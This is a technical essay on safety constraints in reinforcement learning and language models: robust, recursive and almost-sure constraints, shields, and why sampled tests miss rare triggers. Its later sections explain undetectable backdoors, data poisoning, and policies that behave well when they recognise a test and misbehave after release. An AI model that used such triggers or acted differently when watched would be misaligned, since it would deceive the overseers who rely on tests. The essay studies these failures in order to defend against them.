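Under an expected-cost constraint, the best policy may have to randomise, like the robot that had a budget of 25 and half the time took a shortcut with a cost of 50. In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) explain why randomising doesn't work under a stricter constraint. In a robust CMDP, the transition probabilities are uncertain, and an adversary chooses them at every step, within limits, after seeing everything that has happened so far. In terms of costs, a policy is per-step feasible if, at every point it can reach, the cost so far plus the worst-case expected future cost is within budget.

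The robot's expected cost is 25 before it tosses its coin and 50 once the coin has selected the shortcut. Mixing the two routes meets the limit at the first step but violates it at the next if the robot takes the shortcut. Every action the policy might take therefore has to be safe by itself. A mixture of safe actions cannot earn more on average than the best of them, so the robot may as well take the best one every time.

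Ganguly and Ghosh prove that per-step feasibility is equivalent to staying within budget on every path the adversary can produce. A planner can therefore work backwards from the final step, keeping only actions that leave a way to finish within budget from every possible next state. The calculation depends on which next states are possible, not on how likely they are.

That makes the strict constraint hard to enforce from data. If a move brings the sticker into view with probability 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples of that move never include it, in which case the planner would treat the sticker as impossible. Partly for this reason, Ganguly and Ghosh's own algorithm enforces a weaker constraint. It limits the worst-case average at each decision, which allows mixing. With enough samples, it guarantees with high probability that the worst-case average for the whole episode exceeds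 its limit by at most a chosen ε. A planner that knows all the possible next states can enforce the strict version exactly.

### Limits that apply after every observation

A robot with poor sensors may be unable to rule out a violation. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) proposes a constraint for this situation that is stricter than a single limit on expected cost but weaker than an almost-sure limit. In the paper's example, a rover must drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would cause wheel damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B is certain to be clear. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, and the expected cost must not exceed 5.

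If the sensor indicates rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A is 8, and otherwise it is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5. The optimal policy under the usual constraint therefore sends the rover into tunnel A even when the sensor indicates rocks, although tunnel B has no cost. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

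Their recursive constraint requires, after every history h of actions and observations that the policy can reach,

W(h) + V(h) ≤ d,

where W(h) is the expected cost so far, given that history, and V(h) is the expected cost still to come. After a reading of rocks, the rover now has to take tunnel B. After a clear reading it may enter tunnel A, where it still hits rocks one time in five.

This condition addresses triggers directly because a policy can respond to the sticker only if it observes the sticker, so the limit applies again from the moment the sticker comes into view, however rarely that happens. The robot can no longer offset a planned violation with good behaviour in other episodes. It can still accept some risk, such as a 2.5% chance of a cost of 1,000 each time it sees the sticker.

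Ho and colleagues compared their algorithm, ARCS, with CGCP, which limits only the initial expected cost. A violation in the table means the recursive constraint failed at some point in a trial. RockSample is a rover problem, shown here in three sizes. In the tiger problem, the agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger.

| Problem | CGCP violations | ARCS violations | CGCP reward | ARCS reward |
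|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 0% | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75% | 0% | −1.69 | −5.75 |
| RockSample (4,4) | 51% | 0% | 10.43 | 6.52 |
| RockSample (5,7) | 41% | 0% | 11.98 | 11.77 |
| RockSample (7,8) | 36% | 0% | 10.78 | 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 50% | 0% | 1.61 | 1.03 |

On the RockSample and tunnel problems, ARCS earned between 2% and 39% less reward. The constraint doesn't account for all of this loss. Even with a limit so loose that every policy met it, ARCS earned much less reward than the best unconstrained planner on RockSample (5,7), because it searches large problems more slowly.

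### Computing a policy that never overspends

McMahan and Zhu study anytime constraints, which require the running total of costs to stay within budget at every moment with probability one. If costs are non-negative, this is the same as an almost-sure limit on the total. If costs can also be negative, it is stricter, as in their example of a car that cannot run on fuel it will buy later. A policy could not use later negative costs to make up for an early violation, although it could still accumulate negative costs first and use them to offset positive costs afterwards.

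McMahan and Zhu's exact method adds the running total of costs to the state, removes every action that could break the budget, and solves the resulting ordinary problem. This is manageable for the navigating robot because each hazard step adds 1 to the total, so there are only 26 permitted totals, from 0 to 25. Costs with many decimal places can produce exponentially many totals. They prove that the general problem is NP-hard, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit. With two constraints, even finding one policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

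When no violations are allowed, a small increase in cost can also cause a large drop in reward. Suppose the shortcut earns 10 at a cost of 25, exactly the limit, and the detour earns 6 at no cost. If the shortcut's cost rises to 25.01, the robot must take the detour every time and its reward falls from 10 to 6. Under an expected-cost constraint, it could still take the shortcut in 99.96% of episodes and earn 9.998 on average.

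Rounding the running total down makes the problem smaller, but the policy may then exceed its budget by some ε. Reducing the budget by ε beforehand prevents this, at the risk of a sudden drop in reward. In tests on random knapsack problems, the rounded and exact methods earned nearly the same reward. The rounded method handled 100 steps in two seconds, while the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps.

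McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, rounds rewards instead of costs. The algorithm finds the lowest cost at which a policy can earn each level of reward, then picks the highest level that fits the budget. Rounding can therefore reduce the reward slightly but cannot break the constraint. The method runs in polynomial time for a single almost-sure or anytime constraint, whereas no such polynomial-time approximation is possible for chance constraints in general, so in this respect the stricter constraint is easier to work with. The method still needs a complete table of transition probabilities, and its running-time bound includes the seventh power of the number of steps, which is 10²¹ for an episode of 1,000 steps.

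### Blocking actions at run time

All of these methods produce a policy, so they don't help a user who downloads one from an untrusted source. A shield is a separate component that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds shields automatically from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never enters a hazard zone". In an example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a shield replaces the agent's chosen action with a right turn.

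The shield needs the rules, a simplified model of the environment, and the policy's inputs and outputs, but not the policy's inner workings. It will therefore stop the robot from entering a hazard zone even if somebody has implanted a trigger in the policy. This protection depends on reliable information, so an attacker who can deceive the shield's sensors as well as the robot's camera can bypass it.

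According to the original shielding paper, the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee safety during both training and testing if the safety-relevant dynamics are known. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that these dynamics are seldom known and allow for a set of possible transition probabilities. Other methods learn some of the information they need. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future risk, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a network to estimate whether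 a whole sequence of actions will finish safely, because earlier shields without a full model looked only one or a few steps ahead.

Many recent shields also tolerate some risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that shields with unconditional guarantees are often too conservative. But shields that tolerate risk share the weakness of chance constraints, since a policy can confine its violations to a trigger rarer than the tolerated probability.

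For language models that use tools, the rules can apply to individual calls. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the rules in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and check every call before it reaches the environment. They tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a benchmark for tool use. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls, and guarded agents made none. The guard blocks forbidden calls by design, so the more informative result is that task success did not change significantly when the guard sent the agent the broken rule and a hint.

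A harmful call that the rules permit still goes through. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) likewise notes that "certified" safety for such agents holds only relative to fixed tests of what is forbidden or under explicit statistical assumptions. Those tests may rest on fallible judgements, and some actions cannot be undone. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval for irreversible actions as a practical but slow and costly safeguard, and warns that stricter rules may block harmless requests.

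### Language models that track a budget

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the Sauté construction as a language model generates text. The state consists of the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget. Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead samples several continuations, keeps the best-scoring ones and repeats until the response is complete. A continuation receives a large penalty if it has exhausted the budget by the end, or if a small network predicts that it will.

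Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the infinite-penalty problem is safe with probability one if its expected cost is finite. InferenceGuard approximates that policy with a finite penalty, a limited number of samples and a learned predictor. With a budget of 10, it kept 91.04% of responses within budget for Alpaca-7B and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained for safety. Nearly 9% of Alpaca's responses broke the constraint that the theoretical policy always satisfies. The Lagrangian-penalty methods they compared it with sometimes had reasonable average costs but did not keep every response within budget.

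The costs in these tests came from the cost model of Dai and colleagues, so its failings carry over. If it scores a harmful response as harmless, that response uses none of the budget. The proof also requires non-negative costs, so a cost model that gives negative scores would need them set to zero. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, to future work.

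### When the environment can force a violation

An almost-sure constraint rules out violations however unlikely they are, which can make it impossible to satisfy. Suppose in one episode out of a billion somebody steps in front of the robot so suddenly that no action keeps the cost below 25. Every policy then violates the constraint. In the infinite-penalty version of Sauté RL, all policies have the same infinite penalty, so a careful robot scores no better than a reckless one.

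Ganguly and Ghosh assume that some policy can stay within budget on every path. Whether this is realistic depends on the adversary. If the adversary can shift a little probability to any state, the robot must be able to finish within budget even after a jump to the worst one. If it can't, their reward guarantee is empty. If the adversary can only reweight next states that have nonzero probability in the original model, the assumption is easier to meet, but the guarantee no longer covers anything that model gave zero probability.

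One remedy is to require strict compliance only where it is possible and to minimise the violation elsewhere. Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm, which uses a weaker constraint, similarly chooses the least-violating action when no mixture of actions meets the limit. The developer then has to determine which violations were unavoidable, and this again requires a good model of the environment.

Strict limits can also sacrifice a lot of reward to prevent a small overrun. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a robot has a cost budget of 4. One route earns a reward of 3 at a cost of 3, and two others earn 8 at a cost of 5. An almost-sure constraint allows only the first route. An expected-cost constraint lets the robot take one of the 8-reward routes half the time, for an average reward of 5.5. The strict limit is hard to justify if the extra unit of cost is a scratch on the furniture, but giving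 up 2.5 in average reward may be worth it if that unit could be an injury.

The guarantee also covers only the stated distribution of episodes, so a policy that satisfies it may do anything when it sees a sticker that never appears in those episodes.

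## The case that no constraint on sampled episodes suffices

All five constraints are conditions on the distribution of C, which depends on the episodes the policy meets. If two policies behave identically in every episode that the stated distribution can produce, their costs have the same distribution, so they satisfy the same constraints. One of them may still drive through hazards at every step when it sees a sticker that never appears in those episodes. Its triggered cost, M, does not affect the average, any quantile, the comparison with a reference policy, the almost-sure constraint or the CVaR guarantee against tampering.

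An adversary who chooses inputs after release has no reason to draw them from the developer's distribution. On this view, replacing the limit on average cost with a stricter constraint doesn't solve the main problem, because the new constraint still covers only episodes sampled from that distribution.

Developers can narrow the gap by adding suspected triggers to their tests, but this fails in Paul Christiano's best-known example. A model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as finding the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, and behaves badly only if an input contains the solution. Checking a proposed solution takes one multiplication, but nobody has found the factors, so overseers cannot write the test prompt even if they understand the model perfectly. If somebody publishes the factors later, the trigger can start to appear in inputs.

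*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the simpler example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers can put a false date in a prompt, but they have to think of it, and the model may rely on other clues to the date.

A developer could require C ≤ d for every possible input instead of constraining C over a distribution of inputs. This would rule out all of these triggers, but no sample of episodes can show that a policy meets the requirement.

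### What a clean test proves

A test can also miss a trigger that does occur in its distribution. If the trigger has frequency p, the probability that none of n independent episodes contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, a test therefore needs roughly 3/p episodes to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

| Trigger frequency p | Chance that 100 episodes miss it | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected triggers per million episodes |
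|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | about 300,000 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.99999% | about 3 billion | 0.001 |

A policy may pass even if the trigger appears in one of the sampled episodes. If one of 3,000 episodes has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have none, the measured average is 0.33 and the measured CVaR for the worst 10% is 3.3, both far below the budget of 25. Someone has to inspect the individual episodes to find the violation.

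The robot's cost per episode cannot exceed 1,000, so its average cost is within budget if at most one episode in 40 has any cost. A developer can be 95% confident of that after 119 episodes without any cost. The expected-cost constraint is easy to certify because it permits so much. No finite number of clean episodes can certify an almost-sure constraint in this way, since the trigger may always be rarer than the test could detect.

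A system usually runs for many more episodes after release than in testing. Suppose the developer initially considers every violation rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n test episodes without a violation, the probability of at least one violation in the next m episodes is m/(n + m + 1). With 3,000 clean tests and a million episodes of use, this is 99.7%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 19 million clean tests. A developer with good reason to expect a low rate could manage with fewer, but that reason would have to come from something other than the test.

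### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

No feasible amount of testing can detect some implanted triggers, or backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested.

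Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography relies on this assumption. The theorem states that every training procedure then has a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the classifier. The construction uses digital signatures:

1. The company generates a secret signing key and a public verification key.
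2. It adds a component to the classifier that reads part of each input as a message and the rest as a signature.
3. If the signature is valid for the message, the component takes over the output. Otherwise the original classifier decides.
4. To trigger the backdoor, the company signs the message and writes the signature into the input.

Forging a signature without the signing key is computationally infeasible, so no efficient procedure without the key can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing earlier triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

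An acceptance test that runs a classifier on sampled inputs and computes an average, a CVaR or a maximum is an efficient algorithm that queries the classifier. The theorem rules out any such algorithm that detects the backdoor, so the test cannot reject the backdoored version noticeably more often than the clean one. The theorem concerns classifiers with two possible outputs, but a policy could use such a classifier to choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

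An inspector who reads the network's weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Their second theorem addresses such inspectors for a simpler kind of network, called Random Fourier Features, in which the first layer has random weights and training fits only the output layer. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random weights from a distribution that contains a hidden key. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every feature, which reverses the decision. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell this network from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data. However, anyone who sees one triggered input can trigger the backdoor on any other input.

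Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept, and it does not extend to language models because their training adjusts every layer. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can convert any network into a network with the same outputs and one extra layer that gradient descent leaves completely unchanged.

Their own defence averages the classifier's outputs over several randomly noised copies of each input. This cancels triggers much smaller than the noise, without needing to detect the backdoor. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

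### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance if it is possible to recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class. Each function in the class answers 0 or 1.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
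3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is.

The share ε plays the role of the trigger frequency p. The other important quantity is the VC dimension of the class, v, a measure of its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

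max(1/2, 1 − Θ(vε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is far below 1/v, and may do no better than guessing if it is not.

The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function it was given. It labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with that function, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the given function's answer, the defender flags the input. Each sample has at least an 80% chance of containing no input affected by the backdoor, so most of the predictions reflect the original function. For v = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 inputs and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. For ε of one in 10,000, the proof doesn't guarantee that the defender does better than guessing.

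Rarity therefore hides a trigger from a test on sampled episodes but makes it easier to remove by relearning. A rare trigger forces the attacker to use a function that differs from simpler ones in only a few places, and relearning removes such differences. According to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center, where the work began, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For relearning to work on a model with seven billion parameters, ε would have to be far below one in seven billion.

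However, the strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time defence exists whenever a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from examples. For polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, they prove that no such defence exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour.

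In the proof, f is a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The attacker modifies the key so that it still gives the right answer everywhere except at x*, writes the wrong answer for x* into the program, and scrambles the program. Although the two functions differ on only one input, a polynomial-time defender does only negligibly better than guessing. A defender with the original key could detect the trigger immediately, so the Alignment Research Center suggests that records of how a model was trained might make detection feasible.

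Some defences, including one for decision trees, avoid relearning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, every input is equally likely, and ε is 2⁻⁴², or about one in four trillion. If x* reaches a leaf after a checks in f and b checks in f*, the two trees give different answers on every input that shares those bits. These inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs, and their share can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 42. A random x* needs more than 20 checks in f less than 0.05% of the time. In all other cases it needs at least 22 checks in f*, so the defender only has to flag inputs that take more than 20 checks. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic because they use how the function computes its answer, but they have few other examples.

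All of these guarantees require the trigger to be drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which it was. The theorem on rare triggers does not cover a model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, because that trigger was not drawn at random from the developer's distribution. Relearning has another weakness when the adversary is the trained policy itself, because training a new model in the same way may produce the same behaviour again.

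### Triggers installed through training data

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less freedom than one who builds a circuit. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot install a trigger condition that is computationally out of a defender's reach. The theorem assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs used to judge the backdoor, and that information about the condition enters training only through labels marking each example as triggered or not.

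The proof treats the attack as a learning algorithm. Training on the attacker's labelled examples produces a model that recognises new triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them just as well. Any trigger condition that can be installed this way can therefore also be learned.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models classified 86–94% of new sequences correctly, and the defenders' models 85–93%. In the other version, whether a sequence was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than chance, although the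 attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

Half of all sequences in this experiment were triggers, so the experiment does not show how a defender would find examples of a rare trigger. A second experiment comes closer to this case, using a trigger made of several secret strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used an existing method to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

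Kaneko concludes that for these backdoors the remaining obstacle is obtaining representative examples of the trigger. Testing provides no such examples if the trigger never appears. The theorem also does not cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness of training, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

### Searching for failures

Testers can search for situations where an agent fails instead of sampling ordinary episodes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) recommends this approach, called adversarial testing. It argues that standard tests of reinforcement learning agents are very inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety.

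A search changes how often each situation occurs, but testers can correct for this by weighting the results, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose they put the sticker in half of 100 test episodes, although it normally appears in one out of 1,000. Each episode with the sticker then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If M is 1,000, the weighted average is about 1, the correct value, with a standard error of 0.1. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 episodes to be as precise. Importance sampling works only if the search reaches the trigger.

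Worst-case training searches for failures, adds them to the training data and repeats the search. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues applied it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* to a classifier meant to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. People searched for injuries that the classifier would miss, some with the help of a software tool. After training, the average time to find one roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, but an attacker with an extra half hour could still find one.

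The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes other ways worst-case training can fall short. Users may try inputs that the testers never considered, attackers may search with more resources than the testers had, and an intelligent system may avoid misbehaving when it suspects it is in training.

### Estimating a probability without seeing the event

The group proposes estimating how likely a failure is without finding an input that causes it. Suppose a network's output is catastrophic only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low for sampling to reveal. A model that deliberately waits for a chance to cause harm will probably mistake a test for a real chance occasionally. A harmless model's probability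 of catastrophic output should be far lower, so even a rough estimate might distinguish the two.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tests the idea on a simple version of the problem, which is to estimate how often a chosen token (a word or part of one) will be the model's top prediction for what comes next. If the true probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs almost always gives an estimate of zero, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

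One of its methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, appears in the accompanying slides, *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*. The method records the scores that the model gives to all tokens on n inputs and splits each set of scores into a part along an important direction and a part at right angles to it. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² combinations give the chosen token the highest score. With 10,000 inputs there are 100 million combinations, so the smallest estimate above zero falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

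The experiments used small models with one to four layers, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports that its methods had not beaten importance sampling. ARC also gives an example of how an independence assumption can fail. One layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers match. They always do, but an estimator that treats them as independent gives a 50% probability of a match. Accurate estimation is NP-hard in general, so ARC aims for estimates just good enough to reveal deliberate misbehaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still lists ways of handling real-world input distributions among the things the programme needs.

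*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, each defined by a higher score than the last. A probability of 10⁻⁹ could be the product of nine steps with a probability of 0.1 each. If each step takes 1,000 samples, the estimate takes 9,000, whereas direct sampling would need about three billion for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. The method works well if the score rises gradually as inputs get closer to causing the failure. A signature check or a cryptographic puzzle gives no sign that an input is nearly right, so there are no intermediate events to estimate.

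Another approach extrapolates from the worst results seen so far. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each test query produces a harmful response, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let the researchers forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) likewise stresses that one prompt can produce both harmless and harmful responses, so testing each prompt once misses part of the risk.

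These forecasts suit failures that differ from ordinary behaviour only by degree. If a model is harmless on every prompt that lacks a particular password, test results from those prompts contain no trend that points to the password.

Every estimate also requires a distribution of inputs. The Alignment Research Center suggests widening this distribution, for instance by adding noise. In the extreme case of completely random text, every possible trigger has some probability, but the probability of a roughly 300-digit prime factor of RSA-2048 is around 10⁻³⁰⁰. The group accepts that if a model can predict that it will receive a certain input, and the testers cannot construct that input, these measures will not reveal how the model responds to it. It hopes eventually to build estimators that can predict future inputs as well as the model can.

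### When being tested is the trigger

A policy that can tell tests from real use can treat that difference as its trigger, without needing a sticker or a password. It can behave well whenever it recognises a test and misbehave otherwise, so the frequency of its misbehaviour is near zero in testing and near one after release. No choice of test content removes this trigger as long as the policy can still recognise the test.

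Suppose the policy misclassifies one test episode in 1,000 as real use and incurs a cost of 1,000 in every episode it classifies as real. In testing, its average cost is 1 and its CVaR for the worst 10% is 10, so it satisfies both constraints when the budget is 25. If it always classifies real use correctly, its average cost after release is 1,000. The almost-sure constraint forbids this policy because the misclassified episodes are in the test distribution, but a test of 100 episodes would include none of them about 90% of the time.

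During tests, some language models have written that they suspected they were being evaluated. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently in it, but its good results are harder to interpret. If a new model takes fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, either better behaviour or better recognition of simulations could explain the improvement.

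A developer who cannot show that misbehaviour will be rare after release may still be able to show that the model is too limited to do much harm. M is then small however often the model misbehaves, but this argument weakens as models become more capable.

Making tests indistinguishable from real use, for example by replaying real requests, forces a policy to risk exposure in testing if it is to misbehave later. But the Alignment Research Center points out that the policy could still misbehave at random, at a rate low enough to pass the tests. At one violation per 100,000 episodes, it would have a 97% chance of completing 3,000 test episodes without a violation, and would then commit about ten violations per million episodes of use.

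## Whether optimisers concentrate violations without an attacker

Without an attacker looking for whatever harm a constraint permits, training optimises only for reward. A gap in the constraint then matters only if rare, severe violations yield more reward than the alternatives, which depends on both the task and the constraint. Control theory describes the best policy that a constraint permits, and economists have studied a similar problem in traders who work under risk limits.

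### Mixing two policies

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. Route A has an expected travel cost of 20 and a 0.5% chance of failure, while Route B has an expected cost of 10 and a 1.5% chance of failure. If the chance of failure must not exceed 1%, a driver who must commit to one route has to take A. A driver who tosses a fair coin to choose the route has an expected cost of 15 and a 1% chance of failure, which meets the limit.

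This illustrates a classical result about CMDPs. With finitely many states and actions and K constraints, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies. The system picks one at random before the episode and follows it to the end. Ono and colleagues prove the same result for continuous states and actions.

With one constraint, each deterministic policy is a point on a graph, with its average cost on the horizontal axis and its average reward on the vertical axis. Mixing two policies gives the points on the straight line between them, and mixtures together fill the area between the original points. The best permitted mixture lies on the upper edge of this area, so it is either one of the original policies or a mixture of two. Each further constraint adds an axis and may require one more policy.

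Redundant constraints do not increase the number of deterministic components an optimum may need. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (Sun and Pappas, 2026) limits how often each of K sensors transmits and how often they transmit in total. Only one sensor can transmit at a time, so the total is the sum of the individual frequencies. The optimum therefore needs at most K + 1 deterministic components, rather than the K + 2 that K + 1 independent constraints could require.

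Suppose the robot has a safe policy, with a reward of 10 and no cost, and a reckless one, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 1,000. If it is reckless in a fraction q of episodes, its average reward is 10 + 10q, so the best mixture has the highest q that the constraint permits. The average cost is 1,000q, and CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes is 10,000q as long as q is at most 0.1. With a budget of 25, the optimal q is therefore 0.025 if the constraint is on average cost and 0.0025 if it is on CVaR.

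| Constraint | Reckless episodes | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2.5% | 10.25 | 25 |
| Chance, δ = 0.1 | 10% | 11 | 100 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.25% | 10.025 | 2.5 |
| Almost-sure | 0% | 10 | 0 |

Under each of the first three constraints in this example, an exact optimiser commits the worst possible violation in some episodes. The extra reward is small, but nothing else in the problem counts against taking it.

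Suppose a sticker appears in 2.5% of episodes and has no effect on reward or cost. A robot that is reckless exactly when it sees the sticker has the same average reward and cost as one that is reckless in a random 2.5% of episodes. An optimal policy under an expected-cost constraint can therefore be a triggered one, even if nobody implanted the trigger.

### One toss per episode or one per step

A policy that almost never has a very bad episode can have the same averages. Suppose each of the robot's 1,000 steps earns a reward of 0.01 outside a hazard, or 0.02 with a cost of 1 inside one. One robot chooses at random once per episode, and spends 2.5% of its episodes entirely inside hazards and the rest entirely outside. Another chooses independently at every step, with a 2.5% chance of being inside a hazard each time. Both average 25 hazard steps and a reward of 10.25 per episode.

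The linear program for expected cost uses only these visitation frequencies, so it can't distinguish between the two robots, even though their cost distributions are very different. The first robot's cost is either zero or 1,000, and its CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes is 250. The second robot's cost has a standard deviation of about 5 and a CVaR of about 34. But the second robot is over budget in roughly 45% of episodes and the first in only 2.5%, so a chance constraint with δ = 0.1 would accept the first and reject the second.

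Under the Lagrangian method with a multiplier of λ = 0.01, the reckless policy scores 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, the same as the safe one. Every mixture of the two also scores 10, whether the choice depends on a coin, the sticker or anything else that doesn't affect reward and cost. An expected-cost constraint thus neither rewards nor penalises concentration in this example, so what the robot learns depends on details of training. For instance, a policy without memory cannot base its actions throughout an episode on a single coin toss, but it can respond throughout to a sticker that stays in view.

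### When severe violations earn more

The tie occurs because each hazard step earns the same extra 0.01. In other tasks, the first few hazard steps may be the most valuable. For example, cutting the corner of a hazard zone might save most of the time saved by driving straight through it. The robot then earns more on average by violating a little in every episode. Other violations earn reward only when completed. If a wide hazard zone separates the robot from its goal, going halfway incurs cost and earns nothing, so the robot does best by crossing the whole zone in some episodes and staying out of it in the rest.

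The example can be extended with a moderate policy that costs 25 in every episode and earns 10 + x. Under the expected-cost constraint, this policy beats the mixture of safe and reckless episodes if x is more than 0.25. Under the CVaR constraint, x only has to exceed 0.025, because that constraint permits a tenth as many reckless episodes but still lets the robot use the moderate policy every time. CVaR therefore favours small, regular violations over rare, severe ones, even when their average cost is the same.

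The chance constraint has the opposite effect. The moderate policy never exceeds the budget, so the robot can use it in 90% of episodes and still be reckless in the other 10%. For any x below 10, being reckless earns more than being moderate, so this mix earns more than the moderate policy alone and the robot has a reason to use up its permitted violations.

Ono and colleagues show that, in general, mixing policies can improve on the best single policy only if the points representing single policies leave gaps, and that the improvement equals the duality gap of the original problem. For the driver, the duality gap is 5, the difference between a cost of 20 for route A and 15 for the coin toss.

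### What a chance constraint encourages

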